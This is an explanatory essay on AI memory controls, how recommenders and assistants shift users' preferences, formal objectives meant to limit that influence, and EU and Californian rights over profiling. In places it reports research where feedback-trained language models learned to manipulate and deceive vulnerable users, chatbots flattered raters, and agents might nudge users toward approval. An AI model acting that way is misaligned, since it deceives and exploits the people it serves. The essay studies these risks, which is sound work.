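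At the first stage, participants distinguished between describing themselves and giving the system material for a task. One had brainstormed ideas for a course on acting in business and didn't accept that this showed an interest in acting. Others had pasted in someone else's text or shared an account. They had provided the words voluntarily, but had not agreed to let the system turn them into lasting claims about them as people. A system could respect this distinction by showing people each new inference with its evidence and letting them reject it before using it.

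Once a tool has inferred something about people, they may want to correct the inference, let it expire or keep it private. Correction helps the applicant whose job advertisement confused the tool, but it doesn't help someone embarrassed by an accurate inference. At the third stage, participants wanted to approve particular recipients and purposes. One said the company "always must ask you" before sharing with a third party.

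A single switch for memory therefore forces people to give up inferences they find useful to stop uses they dislike. Rules for whole categories match people's preferences somewhat better. Participants were strictest about relationships and most relaxed about interests, but their views varied so much within each category that Monteiro and colleagues advise against outright bans. A ban on relationship inferences, for example, would stop the assistant from helping Ruth with her manager.

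### Expiry dates and fixed labels

Interviews from a year earlier help explain why people may not use the controls they already have. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their twenties, about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed it lasted only while a chat window stayed open, which could lead them to share secrets they thought would disappear. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data, which is a separate use of data with its own setting. One person had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it.

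Even participants who knew about deletion didn't always trust it. One could remove a memory from the screen but doubted that it would leave the company's database. Participants asked for timed deletion. They also wanted to see what the system had inferred, how confident it was in those inferences and how to delete them. One wanted a command to make the system "shut up" about certain topics.

These wishes become more personal with AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, role-play or emotional support. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of companions and similar characters, eight of them about memory in particular. Users liked their companions to remember things. One was pleased when hers asked whether the jasmine she had made last time had dried. Another valued a character who repeated a familiar gesture without announcing that he remembered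 it.

Even an accurate memory could come up at a bad moment. An AI companion asked a woman if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been low two days before. Another user asked for an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold ones, based on an earlier preference. A third user would rather the system had not kept a passing mood at all, but said that if it had to, "one week is enough." An expiry date would suit memories of moods and other temporary states.

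Several people also resented being typecast. One often confided in an AI companion, which inferred that she wanted a listener rather than advice, but she disagreed. Another found that her companion treated her as introverted in every situation, although she was sometimes outgoing. Giving these labels an expiry date wouldn't solve this if the system kept finding new evidence for them. The user needs to be able to reject the generalisation while letting the companion remember a particular evening when she stayed at home. Otherwise she may keep getting suggestions that suit an introvert, and have fewer occasions to be outgoing.

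In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) observed similar problems over time. For 14 days, 19 people used PAIR, an experimental companion that gives emotional support and keeps information between sessions. Over 1,093 sessions, participants found it slightly more helpful as time went on. In interviews, however, twelve said it forgot things, and nine said that their corrections didn't last or that they had stopped making them. PAIR also kept using other information for too long. One participant had mentioned some activities when he signed up, and PAIR treated them as habits although he didn't do them every day.

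The study can't show how people would feel after years with such a system, and its participants were all between 18 and 33. But the complaints suggest that a companion can remember too much and too little about the same person. Quan and colleagues propose letting users set how long the system keeps each detail and when it may use it. For example, a user could restrict a story about a conflict at work to conversations about that conflict, but let the companion use her working hours when giving advice about sleep.

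### Should an assistant ask before using a memory?

If people's preferences vary this much, the obvious solution is to ask them. One of the companion users said she would accept memories more readily if the system asked before using them. Others talked about inspecting and editing what it kept. Nobody objected to being asked, but Guo, He and Quan point out that this doesn't show everyone wants to be asked every time.

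If an assistant used stored information in ten replies a day, asking permission each time would mean 300 questions a month. Ruth would probably start agreeing without reading them, so her agreement would be little evidence of what she wants. Monteiro and colleagues raise the same concern about having users approve every action by a third-party tool, although their participants asked for this. Asking can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The question "May I take your illness into account?" would spoil Ruth's evening out as much as an unwanted remark about her illness.

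Guo, He and Quan therefore designed Reconsider, a set of instructions for how a model should handle each memory. The model checks whether the information is still true and belongs to this user, whether the user permits its use, whether it would improve the reply, whether now is the right time to use it, and how much can be concluded from it. The model can then ignore the memory, use it without mentioning it, mention it, or ask a question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal what the memory contains. If the user has told the model not to raise a topic, it may not hint at that topic either.

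Researchers tested the Reconsider instructions on 80 invented situations with five language models. In one situation, a user has finished an exam and wants to celebrate. With only brief instructions, one model suggested forgetting about the sleepless nights and fear of failing, which brought them up again. With Reconsider, it congratulated her and offered ideas for the evening. Two AI judges compared 400 pairs of replies. Reconsider's wins exceeded its losses by 15 percentage points according to one judge and 23 according to the other. However, the judges often disagreed, and the results for GPT and Claude were inconclusive. When the researchers compared Reconsider with equally detailed general advice about conversation, its lead fell to between 6 and 8 points on the two models tested. No people judged the replies, so the test can't show that users would prefer them.

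Caution could also make answers less helpful. One user, who had earlier mentioned a delayed project and a lease renewal, said she was sleeping badly because of "that thing". With Reconsider, one model replied that it couldn't guess which she meant, when naming both would have helped. The instructions also leave every memory in the model's context, so they work only if the model follows them. A firm prohibition would require software that removes the memory before it reaches the model, just as a feed has to filter out an excluded topic before ranking.

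In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. They suggest that regulators could require agents to let users edit what is held in memory and write their own rules about when an agent needs approval. They warn that too many requests for supervision interrupt people's work, and that an agent might learn to nudge users towards saying yes.

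Standing rules could replace most of the questions. An assistant has little reason to ask Ruth before remembering that she has no car, because she could quickly correct a mistake. It has more reason to ask before storing her first disclosure about her health, turning one bad week into a description of her character, or sending any of this to another company. Mistakes there are harder to notice and sometimes impossible to reverse. Claude's settings already work partly like this, with one notice the first time the system declines to save something sensitive. Under such a rule, an assistant would still ask some people too often and others too rarely, so users should be able to change when it asks.

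### Can users set the terms on which an assistant persuades them?

The controls described so far cover what an assistant knows, but not how it may use that knowledge to change someone's mind. The closest thing to a policy on that is the document in which a developer describes how its models should behave.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means such as evidence and good arguments. Appeals to emotion or self-interest have to be accurate and relevant, and Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Like Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle, this test doesn't require announcing each influence.

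The constitution also uses second-order preferences as a test for reliance on Claude, which is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but it matters if she has said she wants to improve her skills. Unless she says so, Claude has to guess what she would endorse.

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of those values.

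Suppose Ruth writes a standing instruction: "You may argue with me about how I spend my evenings, but give me one reason at a time and never make use of my loneliness." Both documents give a model good reason to comply, so she can set some terms by stating them. But the model has to interpret the instruction, and none of the memory controls enforces it. Ruth would also struggle to tell whether the assistant had obeyed. It could choose a warmer tone because an old chat suggested that she was lonely, and the sources under the reply might not show this.

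A request for more forceful influence is harder to settle. If a user asks the assistant to invent deadlines so that she finally signs up for a class, she is asking it to deceive her. Her permission removes one objection to manipulation, but the assistant has to decide whether she would still endorse the deception at the moment it worked.

Other companies also build products on these models and add instructions that users can't see, as the researchers did with the chatbot that covertly argued about basic income. Anthropic's constitution lets these companies restrict and adjust what Claude does, but not make it work against users' basic interests. Ruth's own limits may be much stricter. For example, an art shop's assistant could recommend an easel to her on a lonely evening without clearly harming her interests, even though she had asked never to be sold anything when she felt lonely.

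## Building limits on preference change into a system's objective

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe acceptable influence in words, which a model has to interpret. Most feeds instead use software that is trained to increase a number, called its objective. If changing people's tastes increases that number, training will favour software that changes them. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to build limits on preference change into the objective itself.

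### Why changing people can pay

A myopic recommender chooses each item for its immediate value. Companies increasingly train recommenders to raise engagement over a longer period, often with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which sequences earn the most reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes such rewards at Pinterest, which favour recommendations that lead to longer, deeper sessions or get people to use the site beyond their established interests. In A/B tests, these rewards increased engagement and the number of people who came back.

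A system with a long-run reward can increase it by finding better items for people's existing tastes, or by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain why some tastes produce more reward than others. The platform may have more content for them, or people with one strong preference may engage more than people with several mild ones. Suppose Ruth likes dating shows and cookery and watches for one hour a night, but would watch for two if she liked only dating shows. Narrowing her tastes would then increase the reward, even if nobody at the company intends it.

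Some researchers design systems to shift users' tastes. Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, give the example of a streaming service that has bought an exclusive jazz catalogue and needs people to listen to it. Their system takes a person's history and a target chosen by the platform, and plans a path of recommendations from one to the other. To lead a science-fiction fan to a comedy, it might suggest *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, then *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*. The reward depends on how much the path raises the person's predicted interest in the target and how likely they are to accept each step. It has no term for whether the person wants to be led to that target. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) notes that most earlier work on guiding preferences does not clearly say how to choose the targets.

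AI assistants can have a similar incentive if companies train them on users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), language models trained on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

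### A ten-day example

Suppose that on each of ten days, a system chooses to show a person either something familiar or something new. With her current tastes, she values the familiar at 5 a day and the new at 2. After three days of the new, not necessarily in a row, her tastes change permanently, and she values the new at 8 a day and the familiar at 1.

If the system scores each day by the tastes she has at the time, ten days of the new add up to 3 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 62 and ten days of the familiar add up to 50, so the system should change her tastes. If it scores every day by her initial tastes, the new gets 20 and the familiar still gets 50, so it should leave her tastes as they are.

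The first score also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over H days, the new option scores 6 + 8(H − 3) and the familiar one scores 5H, so the new option scores higher only if H is greater than 6. A system that planned one day at a time would never choose the new option.

The same numbers can describe two people who want different things. Omar listens to pop and wants to learn to like jazz, which is the new thing in his case. Grace reads long essays, and the new thing for her is short clips. She knows she would come to enjoy them, but she fears losing her patience for books. A system scored by their tastes at the time changes both of them, which helps Omar and does to Grace what she feared. A system scored by their initial tastes changes neither, which protects Grace but leaves Omar with tastes he hoped to change. Either score treats the two alike and wrongs one of them, because the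 numbers record how much each person enjoys each thing, before and after, but not whether they want to change.

### Estimating a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that, before releasing a recommender, designers predict how it will change people's preferences and compare the prediction with changes they consider safe. They represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item she chooses as another list, xₜ. The item's value to her is the dot product uₜᵀxₜ, which recommenders also use for embeddings.

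Nobody can observe a person's current preferences, uₜ, so the researchers train a model to estimate them from records of what a recommender offered people and what they chose. They then predict the person's next choice from this estimate, using an assumed rule about how people choose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they simulate the items it offers and the choice she makes, add that choice to her history, and repeat.

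The method also needs a definition of a safe change. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points. One is the person's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random, which they call "natural preference shifts". They measure the distance from either one as follows:

D = Σₜ E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜ(safe)]

Here E means the average over what might happen. The distance is large when a person values what she chose much more than she would have with her safe preferences. In the ten-day example, with initial tastes as the safe ones, the distance is 62 − 20 = 42 for the new and 0 for the familiar. The researchers then train the recommender to maximise a weighted sum:

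value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by natural preferences

With ν₁ = 1 and ν₂ = 0, the new option would score 62 + 20 = 82 and the familiar one 50 + 50 = 100, so the system would no longer gain by changing the person's preferences.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who all started with similar preferences. They designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift users toward those tastes. The table shows the total value of the chosen items. The penalised systems weighted all three parts of the objective equally.

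| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic | Long-run | Myopic, penalised | Long-run, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-run system produced the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that had no value under their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it probably would not seem slight to a company that depends on advertising.

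These results assume that the researchers know how people's preferences change. When they trained and judged the systems with their learned model instead, the penalised system still scored higher. But the model overestimated the unpenalised system's combined score, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, and outside a simulation a company would have only the estimate.

Neither reference point distinguishes Omar from Grace. Omar's move to jazz takes him as far from his initial tastes as Grace's move to clips takes her from hers. A random recommender that showed the familiar and the new equally often would reach its third day of the new on day six on average, so tastes would usually flip within the ten days and the change would count as natural. Grace's loss of patience would then look safe. Carroll and colleagues accept that a system should not try to keep people's preferences static,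 and they combine the reference points as a hedge, but the combination still depends only on how far tastes move from those points.

### Removing the reward for a change

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove a system's incentive to change people's tastes, without penalising change itself. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to harm it deliberately. A person's preferences and political beliefs are likely examples.

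A system has an incentive to control someone's tastes only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through her tastes, to its reward. A feed normally has such a chain, because what it shows her affects what she likes, which affects what she clicks. A path-specific objective leaves this chain out of the calculation:

- Ordinary objective: choose the action a that maximises U(a, Z(a)).
- Path-specific objective: choose the action a that maximises U(a, Z(ā)).

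U is the total reward, Z(a) is the delicate state that would follow from action a, and ā is a default action. The system evaluates each possible action as though the user's tastes would still follow their default course.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, a path-specific feed would adapt if a friend got Grace interested in clips, but would have no incentive to get her interested in them itself.

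The researchers also tried the method in a simulated recommender where people became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Preferences still drifted, but more slowly than with ordinary training. They drifted somewhat even when the system chose topics at random. The recommendations were about as accurate as with ordinary training, and the calculation added less than 15% to training time.

A system can therefore change people without any incentive to do so. Suppose the clips were worth 6 a day to Grace from the start, slightly more than her essays. The path-specific feed would show them because she enjoys them, and would reverse her tastes as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that accidental effects are unlikely to be bad. They think stability is hard to prove. The method also has a drawback for Omar, because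 it removes the incentive to help him change.

### Whose tastes should count?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should aim for when preferences can change. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function. They then let the reward function change, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

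S is the set of world states and A is the set of available actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible "cognitive states", which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions. T gives the probability of each next state of both the world and the person. R_θ is the reward according to the person in cognitive state θ, so she can score the same event differently at different times. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no plan is best according to every θ she could reach. The ten-day example is ambiguous because she would prefer what is familiar on every day if she judged by her old tastes, but what is new if she judged by her new ones.

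Scoring by current tastes means maximising the expected value of this sum:

Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The objective evaluates every day by the person's initial state if θ₀ replaces θₜ, and by her final state if θ_H does. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such notions of alignment. The table applies them to the ten-day example, assuming that a person left alone would continue with what is familiar and keep her tastes.

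| Notion of alignment | How it judges a plan | The new | The familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her tastes each day | 62 | 50 |
| Final reward | By her tastes at the end | 80 | 50 |
| Initial reward | By her tastes at the start | 20 | 50 |
| Natural shifts reward | By the tastes she would have had without the system | 20 | 50 |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her tastes each day, allowing only plans that leave their natural course unchanged | Not allowed | 50 |
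| Myopic reward | By her current tastes, one day at a time | 2 on day one | 5 on day one |
| Privileged reward | By whichever tastes the designer considers correct | 20 or 80 | 50 or 10 |
| ParetoUD | Must be no worse than doing nothing by any of her possible tastes | Fails | Passes |

Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning roughly follow the real-time rule. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the final rule, because people rate an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest this helps explain why chatbots flatter people, since readers give good ratings to answers that win them over.

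Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also push them into changes that make them miserable, even though it seems safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but hates it once he becomes one. A system that optimized for his initial preferences would persuade him to become a poet and then keep him one, however unhappy he was.

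Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow campaigns to change someone, but it also leaves out delayed harms. A feed with a short horizon may choose clickbait because it earns a click today, while one with a longer horizon would take account of the trust it loses later. Long horizons have a more general danger. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two sets of tastes and an irreversible change, that real-time scoring will favour the change over a long enough horizon if the average reward after it is higher than the best average without it. The ten-day example meets this condition, with 8 a day after the change and 5 a day without it. Even if the first three days were so unpleasant that each was worth −100, a system planning more than 108 days ahead would still score higher by putting the person through them.

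Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also find that changing only the story behind an example, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make the same influence seem objectionable or desirable. The cases of Omar and Grace differ only in their story. The formalism cannot directly express a preference about being influenced, and Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions evaluate the change from one set of tastes to another.

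This would be enough to distinguish Omar from Grace. Let M be the value a person places on having their preference flipped, and add it to the real-time score. Flipping the preference then scores 62 + M, against 50 for leaving it as it is, so the system leaves Grace alone if her M is below −12 and still introduces Omar to jazz. But the designer has to find out what M is, and can't learn that from Grace's clicks.

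### Asking before a change

Ashton and Franklin reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They object to both the 2022 penalty and path-specific objectives because these leave out what users want their preferences to be. A recommender can cause a change that the user welcomes, so knowing what caused a change isn't enough to tell whether it was wrong.

They propose that a recommender that could predict how a recommendation would change a user's preferences should ask whether she is comfortable with that change before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content in advance, but note that the comparison is imperfect because a classification doesn't describe the effect the film will have. They also suggest telling users what the system has inferred about them. If it infers a new love of 1970s musicals and the user says that is wrong,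 it can treat her recent viewing as an anomaly.

Asking for consent makes more sense for a whole series of recommendations. Asking about each video would be useless, because one video changes almost nobody. A system like the one Hou and colleagues built already has a target and a planned path, so it could show Omar both and let him accept them, or let him choose the target himself. A service trying to find listeners for its jazz catalogue would use much the same techniques. Grace's case is harder because her feed changes her as a side effect, so there is no plan to show her. The company would have to forecast the change, and the 2022 simulation shows that a learned model can badly underestimate such changes.

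The question can also affect the answer. Brown accepts that some preferences form only when somebody asks about them. His unhappy lawyer might first realise that she wants to paint when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Wording can matter too. Omar might say yes to "Would you like to discover jazz?" and no to "May we change your taste in music?", though both questions describe the same two weeks of recommendations. A fair request would have to mention the likely effect on his tastes as well as the music.

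*What do you want to want?* (2022), a thesis from Radboud University, simulated a way for users to direct such changes. Its simulated users had meta-preferences and could give corrective feedback when recommendations did not match the tastes they wanted to develop. The recommender included this feedback in its predictions. The mechanism moved users' preferences in the direction they wanted, but it made recommendations less accurate. It also made recommendations and preferences much more alike.

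The success depends on how the simulated users respond to what they see. The thesis used a tool called T-RECS, whose standard model rotates a user's list of attributes towards those of each item she chooses (*T-RECS*, 2021). Simulated users therefore come to like whatever they keep choosing, whereas a real person might listen to jazz for a month and still dislike it. A system that offers people things they don't yet like can be expected to lose some accuracy. The homogenizing effect is more worrying, because it suggests that a feed could grant each person's wish and still leave people with less varied tastes. The thesis does not present the mechanism as a complete solution, because the mechanism serves only individual satisfaction.

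### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran propose that a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only among plans that respect limits on how her preferences develop. They write τ for the whole course of events up to time T, and θₜ for her preferences at time t, including immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. Three of their limits are directly relevant to Omar and Grace.

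**Inner coherence:** Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how strongly the layers of her preferences disagree about what to do in situation sₜ. The factor γ can make distant conflicts count for less, and ε_coh is the most conflict the limit allows.

**Reflective endorsement:** D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with the whole course of events when she looks back on it with her final preferences.

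**Bounded influence:** Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t, where Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here π is the system's plan, π₀ is a baseline, and d measures distance. Δ(t) is the gap between the preferences she can be expected to have under π and under π₀. B limits the total influence over the period.

Two further limits are that a system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and that it should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

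Coherence gives the right answer in both of the ten-day cases because it takes account of what Omar and Grace want to become. Each day on which a person's immediate tastes conflict with her longer-term aim counts as 1. Omar's tastes conflict with his aim until he comes to like jazz, so his total is 3 with jazz and 10 without it. Grace's tastes start to conflict with her aim after the flip, so her total is 7 with clips and 0 without them. A limit of 5 would allow jazz for Omar and forbid clips for Grace.

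But a system could also end the conflict by changing the aim. If the feed persuaded Grace that books no longer mattered, her preferences would agree again and her total would stop rising. Kanwal and Tran say that goals may need revising to support a person's deeper commitments, but their formula counts only the disagreement and doesn't record which layer changed.

Reflective endorsement has a related weakness. Grace judges the change by her changed preferences, so the change itself may have produced her approval. Approval afterwards is more useful when combined with permission beforehand. Grace never gave permission, but Omar did, so if he is glad afterwards, neither his earlier nor his later judgement counts against the system. If he regrets it, as Derek did, the permission was not enough. However, requiring both permission and approval would prevent the system from bringing about changes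 that people would welcome only afterwards.

The formula for bounded influence causes more practical trouble. If the old tastes are at 0 and the new at 1, with the familiar as the baseline, seven days at a distance of 1 give a total of 7 for both Omar and Grace. The total keeps growing as long as the change lasts. After a year it would be over 350, so any lasting change would eventually exceed the limit, even a gradual one the person had asked for.

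Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any moment. It would therefore allow a sudden jump that stays just below δ_max and rule out a slow change that eventually exceeds it. A speed limit would have to compare each day's gap with the previous day's.

The formula also compares averages. If a plan is equally likely to make Omar love jazz or hate it, his expected preferences may not change. A company that averaged over its users could also miss large changes in a few of them. In the experiment by Williams and Carroll, the models manipulated a vulnerable 2% of users. If each of those users' preferences shifted by 1 and nobody else's changed, the average would shift by only 0.02. A useful limit would have to apply to the people a system changes most.

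### Who sets the limits, and can anyone measure them?

Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the limits, the distance measures and the baseline open, and describe these choices as partly moral. If the company makes these choices, it can set B high enough to permit the feed it already has. A regulator could set one limit for everyone, but a limit low enough to protect Grace would also stop Omar.

That is a reason to let each person set her own limits, but "B = 5" would mean nothing to Grace. She could say, "Show me a few clips, but not if I start choosing essays less often," and the company could turn this into a number. The company would still need a default for people who say nothing, and someone outside it would have to check that the number matches what each person asked for.

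The choice of baseline matters as much as the limit. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Omar's new taste is a large departure when measured against an unchanged feed, but it may be no departure at all when measured against a good music teacher. Kanwal and Tran also admit that comparison with no intervention works badly when the person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

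These quantities are hard to measure. Kanwal and Tran suggest that when preferences are hidden, a designer could compare the choices people make in a fixed situation. For example, a company could show Grace the same mixture of essays and clips once a month and record what she picks, using people randomly assigned to a different feed as the baseline. This could detect a drift across thousands of people, but one person's choices vary too much from month to month to show a small change. Her choices also wouldn't show which preferences she endorses. To estimate coherence or endorsement, the company would have to ask about her aims and regrets, which is practical for a few aims she has named but not for everything she values.

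When it is unclear which changes are good, the cautious response is to require that a plan be no worse than doing nothing by any of the person's possible tastes. This is the condition in ParetoUD, the strictest of the eight notions that Carroll and colleagues compare:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is a plan's expected total reward according to tastes θ, and π_noop is the plan of doing nothing. If several plans meet the condition, ParetoUD picks one that could not be made better according to some tastes without becoming worse according to others.

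Doing nothing always meets the condition, because the formula compares it with itself and the two sides are equal. Kanwal and Tran instead say that inaction passes because it leaves the person's reward function unchanged. But Carroll and colleagues allow tastes to change on their own, and inaction would pass even then. In the ten-day example, doing nothing is the only plan that passes. Judged by the old tastes, each day of the new is worth 3 less than a day of the familiar, so a plan with even one such day fails. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

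Yet doing nothing would leave Omar with tastes he wants to change for ten more days, which would break the coherence limit of 5. Combining that limit with bounded influence can also leave the system with no acceptable plan. Each of Omar's ten days is either a day of conflict or a day away from the baseline, so the two totals always add up to 10. If both limits were 4, every plan would break at least one of them, and somebody, most obviously Omar, would have to decide which to relax.

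The strict test also depends on what "doing nothing" means for a feed. So far it has meant leaving people with the familiar. Suppose a company says instead that without its feed, people would have a blank screen, worth 0. Ten days of clips are worth 20 by Grace's old tastes and 80 by her new ones. Both are more than 0, so the clips now pass the test.

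## Legal rights over profiling and personalized feeds

If a company picks the baseline for its own test, almost any feed can pass, so people also need limits that the company can't change. Few legislators had second-order preferences in mind, but several laws set such limits by letting people demand to see their profile, correct it, or have a feed that doesn't use one.

In the European Union, people's rights over profiling and personalized feeds come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has covered the largest platforms since 2023. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their "personal preferences" and "interests". A feed that predicts what someone will watch from what they have watched is therefore profiling them.

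### Seeing what a company has inferred

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, Ruth can ask a company for a copy of her personal data, and the company must also tell her why it uses the data and who receives it. It normally has a month to reply. She would certainly be entitled to her watch history. She could also see conclusions such as "dating shows: 70% likely" or "probably lonely", but only if a company's conclusion about someone counts as that person's personal data.

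The EU's Court of Justice has issued rulings that are hard to reconcile on whether assessments of a person are personal data. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis that officials had written about their cases. The Court held that the facts about them in the document were personal data, but the analysis was not. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam wanted his marked script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. An examiner's comment is an opinion about a candidate's work, so after *Nowak* a company would struggle to argue that an inference such as "probably lonely" is not personal data because it is only an opinion.

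Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue that winning this point achieves little. In their reading, the Court uses data protection law to check whether a company handles data lawfully, and leaves it to other laws to check whether the company's conclusions are sound. Inferences then become "economy class" personal data, with weaker rights. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right covering inferences that are hard to verify and that invade a person's privacy or could damage their reputation. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it needs the inference, and how reliable its method is. The person could then challenge the inference. The company behind Ruth's feed would not have to justify the label "dating shows", but it would have to explain why late-night viewing is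 an acceptable basis for concluding that she is lonely. The GDPR contains no such general duty.

The Court has since strengthened the right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data to reach that result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over an algorithm would not. If the company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs her interest against the company's.

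An explanation in this form, such as "You would have seen more painting lessons if you hadn't skipped three last week", would tell Ruth far more than the source code X published. But the case concerned fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Refusing someone credit qualifies, but showing Ruth a dating show instead of a watercolour lesson probably doesn't, even though thousands of such choices might change how she spends her evenings. She therefore has a stronger claim to see the company's conclusions about her than to have its reasoning explained.

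Another difficulty is that much of what a recommender has learned about a user is stored in embeddings, which are lists of numbers. In a 2023 case (C-487/21), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a copy of someone's data must reproduce it faithfully and intelligibly. Users couldn't understand a printout of their embedding, and a plain-English summary would be less faithful. The case was not about embeddings, so it doesn't settle what a company has to send.

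California's law is clearer about whether inferences count as personal information. The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition includes any inferences a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes. In 2022, the state's attorney general advised that people who ask to see their information are entitled to inferences the business generated itself, even if it based them on public records. A business can withhold trade secrets, but it has to show that the inference is one. A Californian could therefore ask to see an inference such as "probably lonely" without first having to argue that it counts as personal information.

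### Correcting, erasing and objecting

Article 16 of the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but it is harder to apply to a prediction than to a fact such as a birthday. If a system gives Ruth a 70% chance of finishing a dating show and she turns it off after a minute, the prediction wasn't necessarily wrong, since it allowed a 30% chance that she wouldn't finish. In their guidelines on profiling, European data protection authorities discuss a similar case, in which a surgery's computer puts a man in a group with a high risk of heart disease but he never develops it. His profile may still have been statistically correct, but the authorities say he can add a statement of his own to the record.

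*Nowak* sets a further limit, because the Court judges accuracy by the purpose of the data. An exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day, so he can't use the right of correction to change his wrong answers. By the same reasoning, a company could say that Ruth's profile is meant to predict what she will watch. "Reality TV" would then be accurate even if she wished it weren't, and she couldn't use the right of correction to remove it.

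Article 17 lets her demand erasure in some cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data or when she withdraws the consent it relied on. The company could infer the same interest again after erasing the records, so she may also need to object to the profiling itself. How easily she can object depends on the company's purpose and legal basis for the profiling.

| Use of the profile | What Ruth can do | When the company can refuse |
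|---|---|---|
| Direct marketing | Object, without giving a reason | Never |
| A feed based on her consent | Withdraw consent, without giving a reason | Never |
| A feed based on the company's "legitimate interests" | Object, for reasons connected with her particular situation | When it shows compelling grounds that outweigh hers |
| A feed the company says it needs to fulfil its contract with her | Dispute that it needs the profiling | When the profiling really is necessary for the contract |

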